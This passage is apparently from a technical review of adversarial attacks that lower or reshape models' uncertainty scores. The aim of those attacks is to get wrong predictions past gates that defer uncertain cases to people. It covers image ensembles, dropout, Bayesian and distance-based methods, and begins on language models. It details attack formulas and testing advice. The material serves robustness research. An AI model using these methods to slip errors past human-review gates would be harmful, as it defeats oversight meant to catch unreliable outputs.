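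Ledda and colleagues also tested out-of-distribution inputs. They mixed 600 images from CIFAR-10 with 900 from CIFAR-100, which has different classes, so the models could not classify the second group correctly. Without an attack, the uncertainty scores worked reasonably well for rejecting the unfamiliar images first. As the attack was allowed to alter those images more, this ordering became less reliable, and eventually the models rejected familiar images before unfamiliar ones. This happened with deep ensembles as well as the other methods.

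The attack also needs adapting when a model makes many predictions about one input. A segmentation model assigns a class to every pixel, and its uncertainty is usually high along the edges of objects. Ledda and colleagues found that minimising the variance lowered the overall uncertainty but worked poorly at the edges, perhaps because the network has to switch abruptly between classes there. They then pushed every pixel's prediction towards the class that most pixels already had, usually the background. This removed the edges and lowered both variance and entropy at each pixel, with a budget of only 2/255. In the doctor's case, the equivalent would be a scan with no tumour marked and no region flagged for a closer look. The experiment used everyday photographs and a single network with dropout, so it doesn't show how an ensemble trained on medical scans would respond.

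### Pushing the average towards a wrong class

The third objective uses the same formula, −log p̄(c), but c is the most likely wrong class. Ledda and colleagues call it the auto-target attack because the attacker doesn't choose the target by hand. They credit the idea to Carlini and Wagner, who used it in 2017 to get past a detector based on dropout but needed an unusually large change to the input.

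The following example gives five members' probabilities for A as the attack pushes them from correctly predicting A towards B. It shows why uncertainty first rises and then falls.

| Point in the attack | Members' probabilities for A | Prediction | Predictive entropy (nats) | Mutual information (nats) | Gate at 0.1 nats of mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.97, 0.96, 0.98, 0.97, 0.97 | A, correct | 0.135 | 0.0007 | Accepts |
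| Before the boundary | 0.90, 0.70, 0.85, 0.30, 0.15 | A, correct | 0.680 | 0.202 | Defers |
| Just past the boundary | 0.80, 0.40, 0.60, 0.10, 0.05 | B, wrong | 0.669 | 0.195 | Defers |
| End | 0.06, 0.03, 0.04, 0.02, 0.02 | B, wrong | 0.148 | 0.003 | Accepts |

Disagreement rises because the members' decision boundaries aren't in exactly the same place, so some members switch to B while others still predict A. Once the input has crossed all five boundaries, the members agree again, and the attack pushes the input deeper into the region they all label B.

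Unlike predictive entropy, disagreement doesn't have to rise as an attack moves an input across a decision boundary. If all the members crossed together, mutual information would stay at zero and a disagreement gate would not flag the input. Tramèr and colleagues found that the boundaries of separately trained networks often lie close together, so the members may disagree only over a short distance.

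An attacker with a small budget may not get past the middle rows of the table, where the gate defers the case whether or not the prediction has changed. Such an attacker would do better to use the stabilizing attack on cases the ensemble already gets wrong.

The result depends on both the budget and which of the 150 intermediate images the attacker keeps. Attack software normally keeps an image once it fools the model, and Ledda and colleagues found that this produced the rise and then the fall in uncertainty. When they always kept the image with the lowest uncertainty score, uncertainty fell steadily as the budget grew. But the model might still classify that image correctly, so this rule suits an attacker who wants to distort the score and doesn't care about causing errors. Even with a budget of 8/255, the auto-target attack didn't always reduce uncertainty as far as the stabilizing attack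 did.

The budget an attack needs depends on the model. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) applied three standard white-box attacks to CLIP, a network that matches images with text, on 16 datasets. The budget was 1/255, which is one step on the brightness scale and the smallest budget that Ledda and colleagues used. The attacks aimed only to cause errors, but on most of the datasets all three reduced predictive entropy as well as accuracy, leaving the model more confident. This budget was therefore often enough to move an image past the region where CLIP is uncertain. CLIP is a single network, however, and an attack on an ensemble has to move the image past that region for several networks.

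Other experiments have found the opposite. In *Uncertainty Quantification In Surface Landmines and UXO Classification Using MC Dropout* (2025), standard attacks made a network with dropout misclassify an image but also raised its uncertainty well above the 0.222 measured on the unaltered image. The paper interprets this as evidence that the model's uncertainty can flag unreliable predictions under attack. The attacks were not designed to lower uncertainty, so the result applies to an attacker who doesn't know about the gate or ignores it.

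*Adversarially Robust AI-Generated Image Detection for Free* (2025) found both patterns in detectors of AI-generated images. Successful white-box attacks tended to produce low-entropy predictions, while black-box attacks often produced high-entropy ones. The table above suggests this is because an attacker with gradients can keep going after crossing the boundary, while one without them may stop soon after. The paper proposes flagging any image whose prediction has too high or too low an entropy. This would catch a stabilizing attack that lowers entropy too far, but an attacker who knows the two limits could aim between them.

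Comparing several models helps against an attack on only one of them. *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty* (2024) created adversarial examples that fooled a single model, and found that uncertainty measures based on the average of several models were among the most effective at separating these examples from the originals. It also acknowledges that an attacker could make this detection useless by adding a constraint to the attack. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) notes that detectors that look convincing against fixed attacks often fail once the attacker knows about them. The relevant test for a disagreement gate is therefore an attack that targets all the members and the score itself.

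### Reversing the confidence ranking

Galil and El-Yaniv's 2021 Attack on Confidence Estimation (ACE) is designed to make a model more confident in its errors than in its correct answers, without changing any predicted label. ACE does nearly the same thing as the stabilizing attack on inputs that the ensemble gets wrong, but does the reverse on inputs that it gets right.

Let κ(x) be the confidence that the model has in its predicted label for input x, and let ε be the budget. ACE computes the gradient of κ once and then takes a single step:

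x′ = x − ε · sign(∇κ(x)) if the prediction is correct

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇κ(x)) if the prediction is wrong

The attacker then checks the predicted label. If it has changed, they halve ε and try again from the original input, up to 15 times. If the label still changes, they leave the input unchanged. Galil and El-Yaniv illustrate the effect with a photograph of a tank and one of a pair of binoculars, both of which EfficientNet, an ImageNet network, classified as tanks. The network was much more confident about the real tank before the attack, but more confident about the binoculars afterwards.

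They measured the damage by the area under the risk-coverage curve, multiplied by 1,000. The area equals the selective risk (the error rate among accepted predictions) averaged over all levels of coverage, so a score of 64 means an average error rate of 6.4%. The range of possible scores depends on the ensemble's accuracy. An ensemble that is right 77.61% of the time would score about 27 if its confidence separated errors from correct answers perfectly, 224 if its confidence were random, and 559 if it were more confident in every error than in any correct answer.

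An ensemble of five ResNet-50 networks scored 63.8 on ImageNet before Galil and El-Yaniv attacked it. They used two sets of surrogate networks. One set had the same architecture as the target, ResNet-50, and the other was made up of EfficientNet, MobileNetV2 and VGG networks. Pixel values ranged from 0 to 1.

| Budget | Area with matching surrogates | Area with foreign surrogates | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
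| No attack | 63.8 | 63.8 | 77.61% |
| 0.0005 | 82.7 | 74.6 | 77.61% |
| 0.005 | 279.1 | 182.1 | 77.61% |
| 0.05 | 381.0 | 290.8 | 77.61% |

With matching surrogates, a budget of 0.005 was enough to make the ensemble's confidence less useful than a random ranking. Foreign surrogates required a larger budget. In both cases, the attacker knew none of the ensemble's parameters, and accuracy stayed the same because the attack never changed a label. The attack halved its step wherever a label would have changed, so at the nominal budget of 0.05 the average perturbation was 0.023 with matching surrogates and 0.029 with foreign ones.

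A larger area doesn't mean a higher error rate at every threshold. With matching surrogates, selective risk at any coverage above 45% was slightly higher with a budget of 0.005 than with 0.05. Galil and El-Yaniv suspect that a single large step sometimes moves an image past the useful region. They expect that an attack with many small steps would fix this, so their figures may understate what such an attack could do.

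White-box access made the attack much stronger. For EfficientNet with a budget of 0.005, Galil and El-Yaniv report that a user who asked only for the most confident 20% of predictions would get almost 100% wrong answers. The area for that network was 553, and the worst possible value given its accuracy is about 558, so hardly any correct prediction can have ranked among the most confident. They also ran the white-box attack on ensembles of different sizes:

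| Budget | One ResNet-50 | 3 members | 5 members | 10 members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 69.9 | 65.3 | 63.8 | 63.0 |
| 0.00005 | 86.1 | 74.4 | 71.2 | 68.8 |
| 0.0005 | 269.0 | 176.9 | 154.8 | 133.7 |
| 0.005 | 555.4 | 533.4 | 523.3 | 510.5 |

At a budget of 0.0005, each increase in ensemble size reduced the damage, and the area for ten members was half that for a single network. At 0.005, most of this advantage was gone, and the area was about eight times as large for the single network and for all three ensembles. Larger ensembles made the attacker use a larger change, but they were still vulnerable.

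ACE was also effective against SelectiveNet, which learns its own rejection rule, and against dropout. For dropout, Galil and El-Yaniv used the variance over ten random passes as the uncertainty score and compared two white-box attacks. One attacked the variance directly. The other switched dropout off and attacked the network's ordinary class probability. At a budget of 0.005, the indirect attack did more damage, raising the area from about 120 to 624 for MobileNetV2 and from 112 to 566 for VGG-16, compared with 453 and 415 for the direct attack.

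Ledda and colleagues later found the same ordering with a different attack and dataset, and without trying to reverse the ranking. Both studies suggest that an attacker can manipulate the variance better by moving the prediction than by minimising or maximising the variance directly. Galil and El-Yaniv speculate that the class probability gives the attacker more direct control over the distance to the decision boundary. The results also mean that an attacker may not need to know which uncertainty score the gate uses, so an operator may not be able to protect the system by keeping that choice secret.

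Even on unattacked images, variance was a poorer guide to errors than predictive entropy, which is a further argument against relying on disagreement alone. With ten dropout passes, MobileNetV2 had an area of 120 when the score was variance and 95 when it was predictive entropy. For VGG-16, the areas were 112 and 87.

### Are ensembles harder or easier to attack?

The two studies seem to contradict each other on how robust deep ensembles are. Galil and El-Yaniv concluded that deep ensembles were more resilient than a single network, and larger ensembles more so than smaller ones. Ledda and colleagues were surprised to find that deep ensembles were the least robust of the methods they tested, while dropout tended to be the most robust. Uncertainty started at similar levels, but their attacks, with a budget of 8/255, reduced the ensemble's variance to the order of 0.000001. With dropout trained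 into the network, the variance stayed around 0.0001, a hundred times higher.

The experiments differed in almost every respect that could affect the answer:

| | Galil and El-Yaniv | Ledda and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Images | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | CIFAR-10, with CIFAR-100 as unfamiliar images |
| Ensemble's uncertainty score | Highest class probability in the averaged prediction | Variance between members, and predictive entropy |
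| Strength of the attack | One gradient step, repeated only to shrink it | 150 gradient steps |
| White-box budget | 0.00005 to 0.005 | 0.004 to 0.031 |
| Ensemble size | 3, 5 and 10 | 5 |
| Main comparison | A single network | Dropout and a distance-based estimator |
| Measure of damage | How well confidence ranks errors | How low uncertainty falls, and the ranking of unfamiliar images |

Much of the conflict disappears because an ensemble can be more robust than one of its members and still be less robust than dropout. The second claim needs explaining, and Galil and El-Yaniv's results provide some evidence on it. At a white-box budget of 0.0005, an ensemble of five reduced the area from 269 for a single network to 155. Dropout with 30 passes reduced it only from 377 to 343 for MobileNetV2, and from 362 to 334 for VGG-16. Relative to a single network of the same kind, the ensemble gave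 much more protection than dropout did.

But the budgets in Ledda and colleagues' experiments range from about 8 to about 63 times 0.0005. The smallest is close to 0.005, the budget at which ACE had already cancelled most of the ensemble's advantage with a single step, and Ledda and colleagues' attack took 150 steps. Neither study tested the other's conditions, so the change in ranking between small and large budgets is an inference, but it is consistent with both sets of numbers.

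Dropout may have kept more variance under the stronger attack because it is random. A white-box attacker can tune a change to the five fixed members of an ensemble. For dropout, Ledda and colleagues used 30 random passes to compute the attack and 100 to measure the uncertainty, so the attack had to work on versions of the network that it hadn't been tuned to. They suggest that a larger ensemble might be more robust. In ACE's white-box test, going from three members to ten helped considerably at a budget of 0.0005 (from 177 to 134) but little at 0.005 (from 533 to 511).

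Black-box attacks don't produce a clear ranking either. In the fairest comparison, which uses surrogates whose architecture differs from the target's, the ensemble did best against the smaller changes and worst against the larger ones. At a budget of 0.005, the areas (lower is better) were 182 for the ensemble, 213 for MobileNetV2 and 189 for VGG-16, both with 30 dropout passes. At 0.05, they were 291, 275 and 261. However, the networks also differed in architecture and in their accuracy before the attack. Ledda and colleagues left black-box attacks to future work.

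A hundredfold difference in variance probably would not matter to a gate either. A variance of 0.0001 corresponds to a spread of roughly one percentage point in the predictions, and 0.000001 to a tenth of a point. According to Ledda and colleagues, the dropout detector that Carlini and Wagner defeated used a variance threshold of 0.02 on CIFAR-10. A gate with that threshold would accept the predictions of both the ensemble and the dropout network after the attack. The choice between the two methods matters little to an operator who expects changes of several brightness levels, but an ensemble does make a difference if attackers can make only extremely small changes.

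These experiments are old and used modest networks, and no later study appears to have tested ensembles and dropout against both attacks under the same conditions. The benchmarks that Gillis and Trappenberg cite in favour of ensembles measure performance without an attacker.

Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025) wrote the closest recent follow-up, *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, and still described methods designed to reshape a model's uncertainty as scarce. Their main target was a small Bayesian neural network trained on handwritten digits, with letters as the unfamiliar inputs. They raised the predictive entropy of the digits and lowered that of the letters, and found that a modest change to the inputs nearly erased the difference between the two groups. The attack also sharply reduced accuracy at every level of coverage when they kept only the lowest-entropy predictions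 on an equal mixture of digits and letters, as a gate would.

Arce and colleagues ran the same kind of attack on a deep ensemble, with very little adaptation, by treating its members as samples from a Bayesian model. This confirms that the method also works on ensembles, but not whether they resist it better than dropout does. In the Bayesian network, lowering the entropy of letters was harder than raising the entropy of digits. If that holds for other models, an attacker will find it easier to send good predictions to a person than to hide bad ones.

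## Attacks on Bayesian, dropout and distance-based uncertainty

Running five or ten networks requires a lot of computation, so many systems get their uncertainty score from a single model. Monte Carlo dropout compares several random passes through one network, and a Bayesian neural network averages its predictions over sets of weights drawn from a probability distribution. Distance-based methods measure how far an input lies from the training data. Since at least 2017, researchers have proposed using dropout and Bayesian uncertainty to detect adversarial inputs. Others have since broken those detectors and found that several of the early successes came from mistakes in the attack code.

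### Dropout variance as a detector

Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, started from the idea that natural images fill only a small part of the space of possible pixel values, and that an attack pushes an image out of that part. The network saw no training data there, so its predictions should be unstable. To measure this, they left dropout on after training and passed each image through the network 50 times, switching off a different random set of units each time. If pₜ is the list of class probabilities from pass t, p̄ is the average of those lists and T is 50, the uncertainty is

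U(x) = (1/T) · Σ pₜ·pₜ − p̄·p̄

where the dot multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. This is the variance of each class probability across the passes, summed over the classes, and it corresponds to the variance between members of an ensemble.

Feinman and colleagues combined it with a density score, which measures how close the image's representation in the last hidden layer is to those of training images of the predicted class. They tested how well the combined detector separated adversarial images from ordinary images and images with random noise. A randomly chosen adversarial image scored higher than a randomly chosen image of the other two kinds 92.6% of the time on MNIST, 85.5% on CIFAR-10 and 90.2% on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Guessing would give 50%. The detector was trained on examples of the same attacks used to test it.

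They ran two versions of an iterative attack on CIFAR-10. When the attack stopped as soon as the network misclassified the image, dropout uncertainty rose above its original level in 83.4% of cases. When the attack continued well past the decision boundary, uncertainty rose in only 4.0% of cases. The combined detector still worked against the longer attack, but it must have relied mostly on the density score, which fell in 98.8% of cases. A gate that used dropout variance alone would have scored almost all of these misclassified images as safer than the originals.

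Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, then tested ten published detectors, including this one. They began with attacks designed without regard to the detector. Dropout variance caught 96% of the adversarial examples that two weak attacks produced on MNIST, and 95% of attacks on CIFAR-10. (Ledda and colleagues attribute the 96% to Feinman and colleagues' own tests on CIFAR-10, but it comes from this rerun on MNIST.) Carlini and Wagner then designed an attack that pushed the random passes towards the same wrong class, and it evaded the detector in 98% of cases.

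The adaptive attack had to change the images more. The average distance from the original, measured as the square root of the summed squared pixel changes, rose from 2.05 to 3.68 on MNIST and about fivefold, to 1.1, on CIFAR-10. Ledda and colleagues call the change notably large, while Carlini and Wagner say that people could not see it on CIFAR-10. Both descriptions are reasonable. The relative increase is large, but a distance of 1.1 spread evenly over the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image changes each by only about 0.02, or five brightness levels out of 256.

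The density score did worse. On CIFAR-10, an attack not designed to evade it produced adversarial images with a higher density than the originals 80% of the time, the opposite of what Feinman and colleagues had measured with other attacks. On MNIST, where the score did detect ordinary attacks, Carlini and Wagner evaded it by adding a term to the loss that penalised low density.

They judged dropout by far the most effective of the ten detectors. Each random pass uses a slightly different network, so the attacker must find a change to the input that works on all of them. This was about as hard as making an attack transfer to an unseen network. They thought randomness might support a reliable detector if someone could stop attacks from transferring. That would be hard, because attacks often transfer even between separately trained networks, and the random passes all use the same trained weights.

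### Confident errors in Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. Training keeps the functions that fit the data. For a new input, the average of their values is the prediction and the variance is the uncertainty. The uncertainty grows as the input moves away from the training examples, so a Gaussian process seems well suited to catching inputs that an attack has pushed far from them.

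Grosse, Pfaff and colleagues attacked such a classifier in 2018. As Ledda and colleagues describe it, their method looks for a change δ that satisfies two conditions:

p(wrong class | x + δ) > 0.95 and U(x + δ) ≤ U(x)

Under the second condition, any gate with a fixed threshold on U that accepts the original input also accepts the altered one. The attack needs both conditions because a Gaussian process computes its confidence and its variance separately, and a change that raises confidence does not necessarily lower variance.

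Gaussian processes are less accurate than neural networks on images, and they need approximations for classification and for datasets of more than a few tens of thousands of examples. The result matters more in practice because later methods attached Gaussian processes to neural networks.

### Coding errors behind the claims of Bayesian robustness

Despite these attacks, several papers described Bayesian neural networks as inherently robust. In *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) re-examined every such claim they knew of that had public code and had not yet been refuted. They found errors in all of them.

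The largest correction was to results for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow method of sampling network weights. Researchers treat it as the gold standard for Bayesian networks because, with enough computing time, it samples from the exact distribution that the data imply. Carbone and colleagues (2020) and Bortolussi and colleagues (2022) had reported that networks sampled this way kept almost all their accuracy on MNIST under attack. They had reported similar results for variational inference, which fits a simpler distribution to the weights. Feng and colleagues corrected the code and reran the attacks.

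| Method | Attack | Accuracy reported | Accuracy after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | One step | 96.0% | 11.6% |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 40 steps | 97.0% | 2.19% |
| Variational inference | One step | 93.6% | 51.5% |
| Variational inference | 40 steps | 93.8% | 0.07% |

Carbone and colleagues also argued theoretically that the gradients an attacker needs vanish as the amount of training data goes to infinity. Feng and colleagues do not dispute this argument, but say it doesn't seem to support the robustness measured on real networks.

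In 2018, Smith and Gal tested dropout on photographs of cats and dogs, and their results suggested that mutual information could help detect adversarial examples. However, their code left some layers in training mode. It also clipped the noisy comparison images to pixel values between 0 and 1, when the values ran from 0 to 255. The clipped images looked much alike and produced very low uncertainty, so the detector accepted them and seemed good at telling noise from attacks. After both errors were corrected, the detector did no better than random rejection, and mutual information had no advantage over predictive entropy. A stronger attack, which started with dropout off and then lowered the uncertainty with dropout on, reduced accuracy to 2%. Smith and Gal's mathematical account of how the uncertainty measures relate doesn't depend on this experiment.

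Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2021 to make Bayesian networks robust with an extra term in the training loss. In their test, they computed the attack on one randomly drawn network, although the prediction was the average of many. On MNIST with a budget of 0.3, accuracy under a 15-step attack was 3.64% in the original setting and 0.04% once this mismatch was corrected.

### How to test a Bayesian model

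Feng and colleagues derived seven recommendations from these failures. The first is to attack the loss of the average prediction, not the average of the separate losses. Suppose, as an illustration, that five sampled networks classify an image into one of two classes. An attacker could leave four of them giving the right class a probability of 0.9 and drive the fifth almost to zero, say 0.0000000001. The average of the five losses is then 4.69, which looks like a very successful attack, but the average probability is 0.72 and the prediction is still right. If all five gave the right class 0.3, the average loss would be only 1.20, but the prediction would be wrong. An attacker who maximises the average loss prefers the useless result. (Separate losses can still help when the attack aims at a chosen wrong class, as with several surrogates.)

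The second recommendation is to apply the softmax function, which turns a network's raw scores into probabilities, only once. Standard attack software expects raw scores and applies softmax itself, but a Bayesian model has usually applied it already in order to average the probabilities. With ten classes, a second softmax turns a probability of 1 into 0.23 and each zero into 0.09. The flattened prediction differs little between success and failure, which weakens the attack. All the papers that Feng and colleagues re-examined had this error. They also found it, together with wrongly averaged gradients, in a 2021 paper by Wicker and colleagues on provable robustness. In that paper, a network sampled by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo appeared to keep 40% accuracy under attack on FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing images, but Feng and colleagues would expect about 6%.

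Testers should also freeze the normalisation layers and keep dropout on. In training mode, normalisation layers use statistics from the whole batch of images. If one batch is all clean and the next all adversarial, the detector may be picking up the difference in batch statistics rather than the effects of the attack. Switching dropout off would mean testing a different model from the one in use.

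Two further recommendations help detect attacks that fail unnoticed. Testers should monitor gradient size, because very large raw scores can cause numerical overflow and produce gradients of exactly zero. The attack then changes nothing, and the model looks robust. This happened for a large share of the images in Carbone and colleagues' test. Testers should also increase the perturbation budget until the model fails. Any model should fail once the attacker can change an image beyond recognition, so one that still resists the attack probably has misleading gradients. In that case, Feng and colleagues suggest attacking a single fixed network with weights drawn from the Bayesian model.

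If projected gradient descent still fails, they recommend AutoAttack, a standard collection of stronger attacks, because a model is robust only if no attack can break it within the budget. Finally, they recommend designing the attack for the whole system, because an attack that targets only accuracy doesn't test a gate that uses the uncertainty score.

### Attacking the prediction and the uncertainty together

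Feng and colleagues developed an attack called PGD+. It uses 40 steps of projected gradient descent to make the prediction wrong, then another 40 to lower the predictive entropy, all within the original perturbation budget. The order matters because the image has already crossed the decision boundary by the second stage, so the nearest confident prediction is likely to be wrong. Feng and colleagues found PGD+ stronger than 80 steps aimed at accuracy alone and than an attack on a weighted sum of accuracy and uncertainty. Unlike Galil and El-Yaniv's attack, PGD+ doesn't need correct labels, because it uses the model's own first prediction instead.

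Averaging over sampled weights did not protect the predictions of four kinds of Bayesian network against perturbations of up to 0.3 on MNIST, 0.1 on FashionMNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. A 40-step attack aimed at accuracy left the Bayesian networks with between 4.2% and 5.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 4.7% for an ordinary network. The Bayesian networks had no marked advantage under smaller perturbations either.

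To test the gate, Feng and colleagues mixed equal numbers of clean and attacked images and rejected the most uncertain first. Their measure, average selective accuracy, is the accuracy on the remaining images averaged over all rejection rates from 0% to 99%. Random rejection gives 50%, and they put the worst possible value at 12.5% and the best at 87.5%.

Those limits assume that accuracy changes in a straight line as the gate rejects more images, but it follows a curve because fewer images remain. If the gate rejects every clean image first, accuracy on the remaining images is (0.5 − r)/(1 − r) until the clean images run out, where r is the share of all images rejected. The average of that curve is 15.3%, and the corresponding best value is 84.7%. A result of 20% is therefore even closer to the worst possible value than the straight-line limits imply.

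| Method | MNIST, attack on accuracy | MNIST, PGD+ | CIFAR-10, attack on accuracy | CIFAR-10, PGD+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 63.2% | 60.2% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Dropout | 24.6% | 27.3% | 22.9% | 19.7% |
| Variational inference on weights | 35.3% | 20.3% | 19.8% | 19.9% |
| Variational inference on functions | 38.8% | 17.5% | 20.8% | 20.1% |

The last method, which Feng and colleagues regard as the state of the art, fits a distribution to the functions that the network computes rather than to its weights. On CIFAR-10, it and the other two methods all scored about 20%, so the gate was mostly rejecting clean images and keeping attacked ones. Attacks aimed only at accuracy did nearly as much damage as PGD+, which agrees with what Feinman and colleagues measured when their attack continued past the boundary. Against a one-step attack, however, the three methods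 scored between 77% and 85% on CIFAR-10, high enough to make each look like a useful detector.

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on MNIST is the exception. It scored about 60% under PGD+, meaning it still rejected attacked images somewhat more readily than clean ones. The attack cut its accuracy to 0.57%, but many of the wrong predictions remained uncertain. On FashionMNIST, the same method scored 41%, worse than random rejection. The network had only about 100,000 parameters, because sampling a larger one this way would take a supercomputer, and the method could not be tested on CIFAR-10. It is still unknown whether better sampling would protect the uncertainty score of a large network.

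The attack was more effective on out-of-distribution inputs. Feng and colleagues mixed familiar images with an equal number of unfamiliar ones and lowered the uncertainty of only the unfamiliar ones. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, with house numbers as the unfamiliar images, average selective accuracy fell from 78–81% to 15.3% or slightly less for all three methods. This is the lowest possible value on the curve, so the gate must have rejected nearly every familiar image before it rejected the house numbers. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo again did better, with 47% on MNIST and 45% on FashionMNIST, but both results are worse than rejecting images at random.

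The 2025 attack by Arce and colleagues on a small Bayesian network points the same way.

### Moving an input towards a class centre

Distance-based methods avoid random sampling. Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification, or DUQ, trains a network to turn each image into a list of features, and learns one centre for each class in the space of those features. In simplified form, the score for class c is

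K(c) = exp( −d(c)² / 2σ² )

where d(c) is the distance from the image's features to the centre of class c, and σ sets how quickly the score drops with distance. The system predicts the class with the nearest centre, and uses the distance to that centre as its uncertainty. An image far from every centre should therefore go to a person.

With this design, an attacker can both change the prediction and lower the uncertainty by moving the features towards the centre of a wrong class. The prediction changes first, and then the uncertainty falls. For example, suppose the centres of classes A and B are 3 units apart, σ is 1, and the gate accepts scores above 0.7. An image from class A that lies on the line between the centres, 0.5 units from A's, scores 0.88 for A, and the gate accepts it. At the midpoint, both classes score 0.32 and the gate would defer. At 0.5 units from B's centre, the system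 predicts B with a score of 0.88, and the gate accepts the error.

Ledda and colleagues argue that an attack on DUQ's prediction also lowers its uncertainty, with no additional change to the image. In the illustration, this holds when the attack continues in the same direction past the midpoint and towards the centre. An input just past the midpoint is still far from both centres, so its uncertainty is high. An out-of-distribution input is even easier to attack, because the attacker can target the nearest centre and has no boundary to cross.

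In Ledda and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, DUQ was less robust than the sampling methods to attacks on both prediction and uncertainty. When they added unfamiliar images from CIFAR-100, small changes to those images quickly made the uncertainty score less useful, but larger budgets did not drive accuracy among the accepted images to zero. They suggest that unfamiliar images may start so far from every centre that an attack struggles to bring them close. Another possible explanation is that the attack on DUQ took only 10 steps of 0.001, so it could move a pixel by at most 0.01, or about 2.5 brightness levels, although the budget went up to 8 levels. Unless the attack started from a random point, it could not have used most of the larger budgets.

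Spectral-normalized Neural Gaussian Process (SNGP) and Deterministic Uncertainty Estimation (DUE) both put a Gaussian process on top of a neural network's features. They constrain the network during training so that distances between features reflect how different the images are, because a Gaussian process can only recognise an unfamiliar image if the network hasn't given it nearly the same features as familiar ones. The constraint limits how far a small change to the image can move its features, but the limit can be loose enough for an attack to succeed.

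### Unfamiliar inputs, estimator by estimator

Zeng, Yue and colleagues (2022), in *On Attacking Out-Domain Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Neural Networks*, attacked all three distance-based methods and deep ensembles. The attacker knew each model's parameters and raised its confidence in whichever class it already favoured, much as in the stabilizing attack. The gate rejected any prediction with confidence below 0.9. In one experiment, models trained on handwritten digits were given unfamiliar inputs in the form of printed letters; in the other, models trained on CIFAR-10 were given house numbers. No prediction could be right in either case, so an ideal gate would reject every input.

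The table gives the share of unfamiliar inputs that the gate rejected. Zeng and colleagues included ensembles whose members had trained on adversarial examples, with a perturbation budget of 0.1 or 0.2 for digits and 0.016 or 0.031 for CIFAR-10.

| Estimator | Letters, no attack | Letters, budget 0.1 | Letters, budget 0.3 | House numbers, no attack | House numbers, budget 0.016 | House numbers, budget 0.063 |
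|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUQ | 98% | 78% | 40% | 100% | 72% | 4% |
| DUE | 69% | 1% | 0% | 95% | 81% | 82% |
| SNGP | 80% | 17% | 11% | 90% | 2% | 0% |
| Deep ensemble | 44% | 26% | 21% | 53% | 39% or 43% | 76% |
| Ensemble, smaller training budget | 60% | 44% | 41% | 93% | 65% | 42% |
| Ensemble, larger training budget | 65% | 52% | 57% | 98% | 90% | 70% |

An attack budget of 0.016, about four brightness levels, was enough to get 98% of the house-number images past a gate that used SNGP. DUQ was more robust at that budget but failed at 0.063, about 16 levels. DUE lost almost all its protection on letters but kept most of it on house numbers, so results on one pair of datasets are a poor guide to results on another.

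DUE's result on house numbers is also suspect. The rejection rate was 81%, 80% and 82% at budgets of 0.016, 0.031 and 0.063, so quadrupling the budget barely changed it. Feng and colleagues would treat this as a reason to check for misleading gradients. The average entropy fell slightly with each increase, so the attack had some effect, but a stronger attack might have had a much larger one.

Zeng and colleagues converted DUQ's distance scores into probabilities that add up to one so that they could apply the same threshold to every method. This discards the absolute distance, so an image far from every centre can get a high confidence score if it is somewhat closer to one than to the others. A gate that used the distance itself, as in DUQ's original design, might reject different images, so the DUQ figures may not apply to it.

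The ensembles in the table cannot safely be compared with the other methods, because it is unclear how many steps the attack on them took. Zeng and colleagues write that they attacked the ensembles in a single step, but their table captions give ten steps for everything. They also report two rejection rates, 39% and 43%, for the same ensemble on the same images. The results fit a single step better. On house numbers, the plain ensemble rejected more images as the attack budget grew. This would be expected if one large step moved the images past the region where the ensemble was most confident. Galil and El-Yaniv suspected that their own one-step attack overshot in the same way. The ensemble's 76% at the largest budget is therefore weak evidence of robustness.

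Before any attack, the ensembles trained on adversarial examples rejected more unfamiliar inputs than the plain one, especially with the larger training budget. They also rejected more at every attack budget on letters, and at 0.016 on house numbers. But at 0.063 they rejected only 42% and 70% of the house numbers, both below the plain ensemble's doubtful 76%. Zeng and colleagues did not report how many familiar images these ensembles rejected, so adversarial training may have made the members better at recognising unfamiliar inputs, or it may have made them less confident about everything. In the second case, any gain would come with more deferrals of good predictions.

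### Models that predict their own uncertainty

Dirichlet-based models estimate uncertainty in one pass by predicting a distribution over class probabilities. The network outputs a positive number α for each class, which can be interpreted as the amount of evidence for that class. With two classes, α values of 50 and 50 indicate an ambiguous input with plenty of evidence for both classes, while values of 1 and 1 indicate almost no evidence for either. Both cases give each class a predicted probability of 0.5, but a gate can tell them apart by the total evidence, which is 100 in the first case and 2 in the second.

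The prediction and the evidence come from the same outputs, and an attacker who knows the parameters can compute gradients for both. Raising the α of one wrong class makes the model predict that class and increases the total evidence. In 2021, Kopetzki and colleagues attacked these models' accuracy and their ability to recognise out-of-distribution inputs. According to Feng and colleagues, the attacks broke that ability, as Zeng and colleagues' attack did for the methods it was tested on.

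## Uncertainty attacks on language models and reward models

An image classifier chooses from a fixed list of classes, so its uncertainty score can be computed directly from the probabilities it assigns to them. A language model writes free text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and can word the same answer in many ways. How the gate's operator chooses to turn this text into a score determines what an attacker has to change.

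### Five ways to get a score from a language model

A language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary before it writes the next token. On a multiple-choice question, the probabilities of the answer letters work like class probabilities, and their entropy can serve as the uncertainty score. For longer answers, a system can average the tokens' log-probabilities. Some providers hide these probabilities, so *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (2025) separates grey-box methods, which need them, from black-box methods, which need only the text.

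The simplest black-box method is to ask the model how confident it is. Another is to ask the same question several times and compare the answers. Language models usually pick each token partly at random, so the answers can differ, but they should agree more often on questions the model is likely to get right.

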